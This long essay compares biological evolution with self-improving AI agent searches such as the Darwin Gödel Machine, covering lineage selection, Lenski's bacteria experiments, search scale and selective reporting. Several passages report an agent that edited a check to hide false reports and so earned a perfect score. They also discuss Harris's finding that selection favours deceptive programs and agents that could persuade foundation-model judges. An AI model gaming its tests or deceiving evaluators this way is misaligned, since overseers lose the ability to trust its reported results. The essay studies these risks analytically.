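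Mutation can even lead a population away from the fittest type. Picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible organism. Offspring born on a tall, narrow peak tend to fall off it, while those born on a lower but broader peak mostly stay near the top. Biologists call the result "survival of the flattest." In Harris's version, a population on a peak of height $w_{\max}$ multiplies in the long run by

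$$w_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}$$

per generation, where $d$ is the number of traits and $\nu$ is the variance of mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. Take two traits and a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation, so that $\nu=1$. The growth factor is 0.76. For a peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide, it is 1.36, so the lower peak wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

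These calculations assume that each type's fitness stays the same, which is often false when organisms compete. Trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbors shade them. Selection favors the taller tree at every step, but once all the trees are taller, none gets more light than before and each has put more resources into its trunk.

Some biologists defend Fisher's theorem by applying it only to the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes directly, with the environment held constant. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts that the theorem is true on this reading but denies that it shows that selection maximizes fitness, since the rest of the change can cancel the gain. He suggests looking for conditions under which selection does maximize something, then checking whether they held when a particular trait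 evolved.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris looks for such conditions in AI systems that design their successors. The number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, so the same program is very unlikely to appear twice in a search. Harris represents AI evolution as an infinite tree in which each program has fixed probabilities of writing particular successors and no branch leads back to an earlier program. Fitness is again the computing power that people allot to a program.

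A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do. If $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, its lineage exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. B's lineage is larger from the fourth generation on, and after ten generations it makes up 93% of the population. The exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

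A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the program will produce. Over generations, branches with lower exponents dwindle, leaving those that keep the original exponent.

None of this guarantees that fitness will rise. Suppose each program writes only one possible successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Fitness then falls in every generation, because there is never an alternative to select. A temporary fall could also be a step toward later success.

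Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself. Harris calls the second condition $\eta$-locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Once a program with a fitness of 1.9 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.9 in every generation. Only a fitter program can displace them, and that program produces locked copies of its own.

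It is not enough for every program to have a probability $\eta$ of writing *some* successor at least as fit as itself. Under this weaker condition, fitness can keep going up and down forever, and its long-run geometric average is guaranteed to reach only $\eta$ times the maximum. With $\eta=0.1$ and a maximum of 2, that is 0.2.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive partly serves the function of locking, since it keeps an exact copy of every working agent. But the stored copies don't multiply, so Harris's proof doesn't apply directly.

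Even where the proof applies, people may not get what they want. The expected usefulness of the population approaches the average usefulness of programs at maximum fitness, if usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, but less fit programs may be more useful. In the run with the markers, an agent that had solved nothing scored 2.0, while one that had made real progress scored 1.67. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be terrible even with nearly every program at maximum fitness.

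Harris's result that selection favors deception alongside ability follows from the same proof. Under $\eta$-locking and bounded fitness, the contributions of ability and deception both rise to their maximum, because the total is highest when each is at its maximum. The result depends on Harris's assumption that programs pass on ability and deception independently. If deceptive programs tended to write less able successors, the highest total might involve less deception.

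### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by their own coding scores, on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at modifying themselves. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system's recursive improvement depends on this being true. An analysis of the logs by He found no evidence that higher-scoring agents made better edits.

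Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for self-improvement. Their system therefore judges an agent by its lineage. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* introduces a measure called CMP, short for clade-level metaproductivity, which combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants. ("Clade" here means the same as "lineage.")

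Cattle breeders have long done something similar. A bull gives no milk, so they judge it by how much milk its daughters give.

Early in a search, an agent has few descendants, so their results are a small sample. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine handles this with Thompson sampling. For each lineage, the program draws a random success rate from a distribution based on the results so far, then expands the lineage with the highest draw. In the standard version, the draw for a lineage with $s$ successes and $f$ failures comes from a Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution. Suppose one lineage has solved 4 of 12 tasks and another has solved 7 of 12. The first would still get the higher draw about 12% of the time. If the results were 40 and 70 out of 120, it would almost never get the higher draw.

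Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every agent's true CMP could do what a Gödel machine does, but without having to prove anything about its own code. A real search can only estimate CMP from descendants that already exist.

Choosing parents this way is closer to selecting on the lineage exponent than on immediate fitness, and it can favor an agent whose own score is mediocre. But the descendants are still scored on the benchmark, so if an agent passed on a trick like removing the markers, its whole lineage would look productive.

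### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also use their two-action model to study how a population recovers from a faulty evaluator. Suppose, as before, that the best share of individuals choosing the first action has risen from 40% to 60%, but the evaluator mistakenly sets the target at 70%, and the agents search and learn toward it. One individual in 10,000 belongs to an accurate lineage that stays at 60% throughout.

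By the evaluator's standard all goes well. Theorem 5 shows that measured regret, the growth that agents seem to lose by missing the evaluator's target, falls at a long-run rate of 0.82 per generation. That is exactly as fast as with a correct evaluator. True regret settles at

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.0226$$

and does not go away.

The agents get better and then worse. If every variant made an average-sized move, the share choosing the first action would rise from 40% to 50%, 56% and then 61% over three generations. That last figure is almost ideal, but the share would then pass the optimum and continue toward 70%, while the evaluator kept reporting progress.

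Selection eventually corrects the population, because the accurate lineage grows faster than the agents by 0.0226 per generation. The population's true regret then falls at twice that rate, or 0.045. Generating more variants would raise the 0.82 but not the 0.045. The accurate lineage starts out rare, so at this rate it needs roughly 400 generations to become half the population. A smaller error causes a smaller loss but takes longer to correct. If the evaluator aimed for 61%, the accurate lineage would need about 44,000 generations.

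This correction works only because real outcomes determine how many offspring the accurate lineage leaves, whatever the evaluator reports. A search that selects only by benchmark has no lineage whose reproduction depends on real outcomes. If selection followed the evaluator's reports, the accurate individuals would lose. Users of the finished agents could provide an outside check by abandoning those that don't help, but they would have to notice the problem first.

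### Objective tests and human judges

Harris advises rewarding objective performance so that programs gain no advantage from deceiving human evaluators, but concedes that programs might still raise their scores in unintended ways.

This advice has a limit, because objective tests remove the reward for charming an evaluator but can still reward hiding evidence. In the case of the missing markers, an automatic check gave agent 114 a perfect score because an edit kept the check from detecting false reports. The score would have misled anyone who relied on it.

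People can also inspect agents without letting their opinions decide which ones reproduce. But if they discard the agents they catch cheating and continue the search, the agents whose cheating is hardest to detect have an advantage. It is safer to repair the test and restart the search.

Earlier self-improving programs relied on people more directly. EURISKO, from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

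### Scores for novelty and interest

Another option is novelty search, which rewards agents for being new instead of for being good at a task. But its measure of how much agents differ is also a stand-in for the differences that matter to the designer. If the measure compared agents' code line by line, an agent could score well by renaming all its variables.

Some recent systems use a foundation model to judge what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues describe these models as proxies for human judgments of interest, and cite earlier work arguing that optimizing a numerical measure often has pathological results. A foundation model could recognize that renaming variables is trivial. But an agent might write code or descriptions that appeal to the foundation model, and persuasiveness would then help the agent succeed, much as deception does in Harris's model. The foundation model also learned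 from existing human writing, so it might overlook a discovery unlike anything people have written about.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such judge and keeps every working agent, interesting or not. The paper mentions keeping only the most interesting ones as a possible extension.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best-known result is on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that no longer serves its purpose. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The tests for one task required a function called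 `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name, so the tests rejected correct solutions that used a different one.

Models had also seen some of the answers. The tasks come from public software projects, which many companies use as training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its identification number.

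The faulty tasks make very high scores hard to interpret. The audit found about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 97%, as Claude Opus 5 did in Vals AI's ranking, fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the faulty ones. To pass those, it may have remembered what the original programmers wrote or guessed it from the surrounding code. We therefore can't tell from the score how much of the model's success comes from programming skill, though it may well be an excellent programmer.

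The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is easier to trust. The foundation model stayed the same throughout the run, so it can't have memorized more answers, although better tools may have helped it use any it had already memorized. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on Polyglot, which is less likely to appear in training data, and scores rose there too.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a separate audit found 15% to 24% of them unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models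 copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Can agents outgrow their benchmark?

The hidden-objective inference starts from the premise that evolution has an objective because it favors variants that leave more descendants. But if an objective is a quantity that the process reliably increases, average fitness doesn't qualify, since mutation or environmental changes caused by other organisms can lower it, so the premise fails. The inference's conclusion is still true of today's self-improving agents, but for a reason unrelated to evolution. People wrote a score into each search because they wanted something from it.

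People who make the escape inference expect agents to develop abilities their benchmark doesn't measure. Agent 114 escaped its benchmark only in the sense that its score no longer depended on solving the problem, which would not lead to new abilities.

Selection also weakens when agents approach a perfect score without cheating, because their scores barely differ. In Fisher's theorem, the effect of selection is proportional to the variance in fitness. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, an agent with no children has a weight of 0.989 if it solves 95% of its tasks and 0.991 if it solves 97%, so the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

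The benchmark then works much like a pass mark. Agents can vary freely as long as they pass, so new abilities have more room to appear than in a search that always favors the top scorer. But the search would not favor useful new abilities over useless ones. Wolves that become faster soon have to catch faster deer, whereas a fixed benchmark stays equally hard until people replace it.

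## How much searching is done

A stalled search may need a better test or just more time. Evolution has had far more time than any AI system, and far more organisms to work with. This difference of scale covers four quantities that can change independently: how many variants are alive at once, how many generations follow one another, how many variants appear in total, and how many resources each trial uses.

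### Cells, agents and dollars

*Prokaryotes: The unseen majority* (Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe, 1998) estimates that 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells are alive at any time. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (Crockford and colleagues, 2023) estimates, from the energy that photosynthesis has supplied over Earth's history, that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, so if the number of living cells had always been the same, cells would have been replaced every 2 to 17 years on average. Bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in a warm broth, but many wild ones live deep underground with almost no food, so it is hard to estimate the number of generations from the number of years.

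The number of cells is also a poor measure of the number of variants. Most cell divisions copy the DNA without a single error, so most of those 10³⁹ cells were not new variants.

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs very few trials, each of which is a new variant. Its SWE-bench run spent about $22,000 on 80 agents, or $275 each. Only 41 could still edit code, so no lineage of working agents can have been longer than 41 generations. The cost of a trial depends mostly on the test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks costs $350 on SWE-bench but only $5 on Polyglot, which uses a cheaper model.

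Better agents also tend to cost more to run, because they make several attempts at a task or check their own work. The comparison runs without self-improvement and without the archive cost only about $10,000 each, while the full method cost more than twice as much. All the runs lasted 80 iterations and tried the same number of variants. The full method's lead might shrink if the other versions could spend the difference on more agents.

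Some searches in 2026 were much larger. Lo and Zhao describe one in which roughly 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked at the same time for about 88 hours, sharing what they found. That is about 100 years of work for a single agent. The agents proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time under smooth external forcing, then spent another 17 hours on a computer-checked version of the proof. But they were searching for a proof, not for better versions of themselves. Searches that rewrite agents are usually closer in size to AIDE²'s, which tried 99 rewrites in eight days.

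### Lenski's twelve flasks

The contrast between evolution and agents is easier to measure in a laboratory than in the wild. On 24 February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski put *E. coli* into twelve flasks of the same simple medium, in which glucose was the first food to run out. The twelve populations were identical except for a harmless genetic marker.

In *From Here to Eternity*, Fox and Lenski (2015) describe how researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium every day. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations, and then starve until the next day. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the researchers freeze part of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so an ancestor can be thawed and made to compete with its descendants. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so spontaneous mutations provide all the variation, as Lenski explains in *What is adaptation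 by natural selection?*.

Lenski planned to run the experiment for 2,000 generations, which would take a little less than a year. The populations had passed 60,000 generations by 2015 and 80,000 in 2024. By then, Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas had taken them over.

The medium has always contained citrate as well as glucose. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations none of the twelve populations did. By generation 31,500, some bacteria in one population had begun to use it, and their flask later became unusually cloudy. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* gives their final density as about 2 × 10⁸ cells per milliliter, four times the ancestor's. None of the other populations has evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen.

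The long wait had two possible explanations. The change might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it might need an ordinary mutation that works only in bacteria that already have certain other mutations. To find out which, Blount, Borland and Lenski thawed bacteria frozen at different points in the population's history and let them evolve again (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008). If the mutation was just rare, the ancestor should have been as likely to produce it as its descendants were.

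The ancestral bacteria did not evolve citrate use in 8.4 trillion cells, a number that one flask would take about 46 years to produce. Bacteria from the first 15,000 generations did not evolve it in another 9 trillion cells. Bacteria from later samples evolved it several times in much smaller searches, so some mutation present by generation 20,000 must have made citrate use easier to evolve. The success of a search therefore depended on which bacteria it started from, not only on how many cells it covered.

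Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) disputed that the change is inherently difficult. They made citrate the main food, gave the bacteria longer to adapt, and obtained citrate users 46 times, in as few as 12 to 100 generations. In Lenski's flasks, a bacterium that used citrate badly gained very little, because it had glucose to eat and only a day before the next transfer. The two experiments support different conclusions about how much the bacteria's history mattered, but the number of cells mattered less than the starting point in Lenski's experiment and less than the reward for partial success in the other.

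### One day in a flask

Each flask holds 10 milliliters, and at the end of the day it contains about 5 × 10⁷ cells per milliliter, or 5 × 10⁸ in all. About 5 × 10⁶ of them came from the previous day, so 4.95 × 10⁸ are new. Wielgoss and colleagues (2011) estimated from the DNA of these same populations that each letter mutates with a probability of 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per generation, and the genome has about 4.6 million letters. The number of new mutations in one flask in one day is therefore about

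$$4.95\times10^{8}\;\times\;8.9\times10^{-11}\;\times\;4.6\times10^{6}\;\approx\;200{,}000$$

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks. A flask of bacteria produces 200,000 mutations in a day, which is 2,500 for each of those agents, and would produce 2.8 million in two weeks.

| | One flask | Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|
| Present at once | up to 500 million cells | up to 42 agents in the archive |
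| Generations | over 80,000 since 1988 | at most 41 |
| New variants in two weeks | about 2.8 million mutations | 80 agents |
| Cost | a quarter of a milligram of glucose a day | about $275 per agent |

About 15 million new mutations occur in a flask over 500 generations. Lenski realized from earlier experiments that only one or two beneficial mutations might spread through a whole population in several hundred generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine can manage with 80 variants only because a model trained on a great deal of code can replace many blind trials with an informed guess.

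A single mutation is also a much smaller change than a typical edit to an agent. The genome allows about 14 million different single-letter changes, and the bacteria in a flask produce roughly that many mutations within ten weeks. After that, more and more of the new mutations repeat earlier ones, although they may occur in bacteria that have since changed in other ways.

### Natural limits

Evolution's search has several limits. The amount of glucose in Lenski's flasks determines how many cells can grow, as light and food do in the wild.

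Generation time also limits the search, and more generations can mean a smaller population. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes an experiment in which researchers grew *E. coli* in 10 milliliters of broth and moved a milliliter, a microliter or a nanoliter to fresh broth each day. After the largest transfer, the bacteria must multiply tenfold to regain their numbers, which takes about 3.3 generations. After the smallest, they must multiply ten-million-fold, which takes about 23. The populations with the most generations per day are therefore the ones that shrink the most at each transfer.

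When a population shrinks, what survives depends heavily on chance, an effect called genetic drift. In Lenski's experiment, a mutation that arises at the start of a day has about 100 copies by the end of it, and on average one of them is transferred. If the mutation makes no difference to growth, there is a 37% chance that no copies are transferred. A mutation that arises in the last division of the day has a 99% chance of being left behind, however useful it is. In general, selection can barely act on an advantage much smaller than one divided by the population size.

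Mutation limits evolution too. Without it there would be nothing to select, but harmful mutations accumulate when the rate is too high. Even below that point, more mutation doesn't always help. Several of Lenski's populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and the laboratory ran a separate experiment with 48 populations to test whether this sped up adaptation. De Visser and colleagues (1999) reported that it did so only in small or already well-adapted populations. In a large population of bacteria that never exchange genes, several good mutations tend to arise in different cells at about the same time. The descendants of those cells then compete, and all but one of the mutations are usually lost.

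Evolution is bounded, tightly in places, but unlike in an agent search, nobody sets the bounds or decides when it ends. Lenski's experiment is in between, because people chose the amount of glucose and the size of the transfer, and the experiment needs funding and someone to tend the flasks every day. Lenski's first application for funding failed. In 2020 the laboratory stopped the experiment because of the pandemic, and months later it restarted the populations from the freezer.

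### Stopping before the end

If Lenski had stopped at 2,000 generations as planned, nobody would have known that his bacteria could evolve to use citrate. Likewise, when any search stops because its budget has run out, the results can't show whether there was more to find.

Growth rates in the twelve flasks illustrate how hard it is to tell. The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as Lenski had expected. Such a curve could be approaching a ceiling, or it could keep rising forever at a slowing pace. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, found that a curve without a ceiling fitted 50,000 generations of data better. If $t$ is the number of generations, fitness relative to the ancestor is roughly

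$$w(t)=(1+0.005\,t)^{0.095}$$

This gives 1.36 at generation 5,000, 1.45 at 10,000 and 1.69 at 50,000. Now take a curve that does have a ceiling,

$$w(t)=1+\frac{0.602\,t}{t+3{,}300}$$

which can never exceed 1.602. Between generations 5,000 and 10,000, the two curves differ by less than 0.005. A researcher who had data only from that period could not tell them apart, but the first curve passes the second one's ceiling at about generation 28,000. Fox and Lenski list the evidence that fitness can go on rising essentially without limit, even in a constant environment, among the experiment's surprises.

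A long stretch without improvement isn't conclusive either. Suppose every agent's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, with no upper limit. After 80 draws, the chance that none of the next 80 would beat the best so far is 80/160, or one half. A search could therefore double in length without progress and still have better agents left to find. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a score would have kept rising if the money hadn't run out.

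The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents. Resuming the run could reveal more, since an archive preserves agents at least as well as a freezer preserves bacteria.

### Larger artificial worlds

If scale alone produced evolution's long record of innovation, any evolving system should become open-ended once it is big enough and runs for long enough. Programmers can test this directly with artificial life, because they can make a digital world larger and change nothing else.

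Parasites and arms races appeared early in Tierra's runs, and then new developments stopped appearing. Its creator, Thomas Ray, later ran a version across a network of computers, hoping that a larger and more varied environment would lead to more complex programs. The programs in that version began with two specialized types of cell, and evolution kept both but did not add a third.

Avida, a later system in the same tradition, rewards programs with extra processing time for performing logical operations. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). The hardest operation, called EQU, compares two numbers and reports where their digits match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations rewarded only for EQU went through more programs, an average of 21.5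 million different ones, against 12.2 million for the others. As with citrate, rewards for the intermediate steps mattered more than the number of variants.

Both worlds fall short of what Stock and Gorochowski describe as unbounded evolution, in which new adaptations keep appearing with no visible limit to their diversity. They take this category from Bedau and colleagues, who devised statistics to distinguish unbounded from bounded evolution and applied them to the fossil record. Stock and Gorochowski conclude that researchers are still far from reproducing nature's open-endedness.

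The best candidate is Geb, a world that Alastair Channon built in the 1990s. Its inhabitants' brains are small neural networks that grow according to their genes. They reproduce and kill one another through their own actions, and Channon gave them no score to maximize. Geb was the first artificial system to pass Bedau's test for unbounded evolution.

Channon then tested how Geb responds to scale in *Maximum individual complexity is indefinitely scalable in Geb* (2019). Some runs lasted years and included billions of births. The complexity of the most complex individual leveled off when Channon enlarged only the world, which allows a larger population, or raised only the number of neurons an individual could have. When Channon increased both together, complexity kept rising as far as the experiments went.

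But complexity in Geb increased only with the logarithm of the scale. If going from a thousand individuals to a million adds some complexity, adding the same amount again takes a billion. This rate is discouraging for anyone who hopes to match evolution by buying more computers, but it may be particular to Geb, which is very simple compared with a forest or a programming language.

Lo and Zhao's model has similar diminishing returns. In their main example, generating one variant adds 0.614 to the rate of adaptation. Ten variants add 1.218, a hundred add 1.367, and an infinite number would add only 1.386. The hundredth variant adds almost nothing unless each variant can also achieve more.

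### Evolution's computation and Kaplan's

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to express evolution's whole search as a quantity of computation. Cotra wanted to forecast how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and used evolution as one of several biological reference points. The calculation begins with the first neurons, about a billion years ago, and treats the average animal since then as a tiny worm. With about 10²¹ worms alive at once, 10⁴ operations per second in each nervous system and roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

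$$10^{21}\times10^{4}\times10^{16}=10^{41}$$

operations. Cotra gave this figure only a 10% weight in the forecast and regarded it as a very conservative estimate.

The figure may overstate how much searching is needed to produce intelligence. Selection among those worms mostly favored whatever helped them digest bacteria, resist parasites or survive a drought, and very little of it favored cleverer worms. A search aimed at intelligence could skip nearly all of this. But the figure may also be too low, because it counts only what happened inside nervous systems. Anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the worms' bodies and the soil around them, and might need more searching if evolution was lucky the first time.

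The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built highly capable models with a tiny fraction of that computation. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's data on how its models have improved. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Cotra's figure is a million billion times larger than 10²⁶. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov suggests that the largest models probably exceeded 10²⁶.

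Claude learned from what people have written, so its training started from the products of brains that had already evolved. Anthropic's search was therefore not necessarily a million billion times more efficient than evolution's.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that recent growth in model capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan also considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. This measure can mislead too. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same loss, 机器之心 reports, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities because of the later training.

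Yet Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because the number of operations in one training run measures the computation for only a single trial. A company also needs computers for all the experiments that come before that run, for generating training data, and for reinforcement learning. Better algorithms can keep the computation per trial low while the number of trials grows.

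Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That would pay for about 450,000 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of the money goes to serving customers, but published searches are still small compared with what a large company could afford.

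*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that the best way known to turn a fixed amount of computation into ability is to train one big model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. A company therefore has reason to try few variants. Evolution didn't have that option, because a population can't pool its energy into one enormous organism.

### Consequences for the pace and escape inferences

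The pace inference compares evolution's billions of years with AI's few, but years are not among the four quantities, and converting them requires knowing the other numbers. Cells in a flask go through more generations in a week than the Darwin Gödel Machine did in its whole run, while an average wild cell may take years to complete one. Evolution's record also can't show what happens when somebody multiplies the budget by 90 in three years, because no wild population has had its food supply increased like that for long.

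Only evidence from AI can settle whether a bigger budget speeds up AI. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

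Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share due to AI is below half, since researchers who get more done also need more computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor, human or artificial, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. With the same computers, labor would have to grow about 3.5 times to double the rate of progress. If computing power grew in step, both would only have to double. In this model, a company with unlimited AI researchers would still be held back by the cost of its trials, much as Lenski's bacteria are held back by their glucose. The exponents are assumptions, though, and a model that could predict the results of experiments would need to run fewer of them.

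Evolution innovated at a scale no agent search has approached, which is a problem for the escape inference. Stock and Gorochowski distinguish innovations that improve performance within a way of life from those that open up a new one. All twelve of Lenski's populations became better at growing on glucose, but only one has evolved the ability to live on citrate, and that took more than 30,000 generations. An agent that outgrew its benchmark would be making the second, rarer kind of innovation, so a run of 80 agents without one is very weak evidence that it can't happen.

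Some evidence suggests that the agents' gains extend beyond the benchmark used to select them. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. But both benchmarks measure programming, so this is still closer to bacteria growing better on glucose than to their evolving the ability to use citrate.

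More money alone might not change that. In Geb, complexity leveled off when the population grew but the limit on each individual's brain stayed the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a comparable limit because its foundation model never changes, no matter how many agents the search produces. Letting agents also retrain the model could raise that limit, but each trial would cost far more, so the same budget would pay for many fewer trials.

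## Which results anyone gets to see

A larger search is more likely to produce a high score by luck. If a team tests a hundred agents and reports the best score, that score reflects good luck as well as ability. Selective reporting affects most evidence about self-improving agents, because people choose which runs to finish, repeat and publish, and which agent to report. Nobody makes such choices about evolution, but the evidence about it is also selected, because anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must be on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

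### Luck in the best score

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each of which would solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and tests each one on 60 tasks. An agent solves 24 on average, but chance moves the number up or down with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{60\times0.4\times0.6}\approx3.8$$

tasks. The best of 80 results is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, which is 33 tasks, or 55%. The winner looks 15 points better than the average agent, although all 80 are equally good.

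If the team now gives the winner 140 new tasks, it solves about 56 of them, or 40%, because its luck doesn't carry over. Pooling the two tests gives 89 out of 200, or about 45%, which is closer to the truth but still too high because it includes the 60 tasks on which the winner was lucky. The score on the 140 new tasks alone is unbiased.

The Darwin Gödel Machine pools its tests in this way. Zhang and colleagues knew that scores were noisy, so they gave the most promising agents a longer test of 200 tasks, but these included the 60 tasks the agents had already taken. The best agent's score of 50.0% is therefore probably a little too high. Luck can't explain most of the improvement over the starting agent's 20%, though. If all 41 working agents had been no better than the starting agent, and all had taken the full 200 tasks, the best would have scored about 26%.

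Even that figure overstates the role of luck, because it assumes every task is equally hard. If all the agents could solve the same 40 tasks and none of the other 160, they would all score 20% every time. Luck in testing also differs from the luck in editing that Rong He simulated, where some agents really were better than others and selection kept them.

A lucky score can also misdirect a search while it is running. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, an agent with no children has a weight of 0.62 if it scores 55% and 0.27 if it scores 40%. The lucky winner in the example would be more than twice as likely to become a parent as an equally good agent that scored 40%. After the longer test, its weight would fall to 0.37.

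In the Polyglot run, the best agent's score fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent's score barely changed, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy. Just over two thirds of the best agent's apparent gain over the starting agent remained on the full benchmark.

### Repeated runs and unpublished ones

A whole run can also do well by luck. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method three times on Polyglot and got similar results each time, but they ran it only once on SWE-bench, where two more runs would have cost about $44,000.

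Repeating a run shows whether its result is typical, but it doesn't remove the bias from picking the best agent, because each run's result is still the score of its best agent. If the team in the example repeated its search of 80 equal agents, its best score would be about 55% each time, with a standard deviation of only about 3 points. So the close agreement among the three Polyglot runs, which averaged 40.7%, doesn't show that their best agents can really solve 40.7% of such tasks.

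Readers also can't see unpublished runs. Suppose ten teams each try a method that doesn't work, and each has a 10% chance of getting an impressive result by luck. There is a 65% chance that at least one team gets such a result. If only successful teams publish, the method will appear to have worked every time anyone tried it.

Publishing a run's full logs solves part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues did so, which let He count the edits that broke agents or made them worse. But the logs don't cover earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold for the longer test after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were, so the published run was not their first.

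Secondary analyses have the same limitation. When Li and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with three related systems, they used published results and did not rerun any of the systems. They also designed a small experiment on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and released its protocol and code before they had a completed run to report. If more teams announced their experiments in advance, readers could ask what happened to those whose results never appeared. Medical researchers register clinical trials for this reason.

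### Testing the winner somewhere else

The best protection against a lucky winner is to test it on something that wasn't used to choose it. Zhang and colleagues did this by testing their best agents on the other benchmark, and they also tried them with other foundation models.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
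| SWE-bench agent using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

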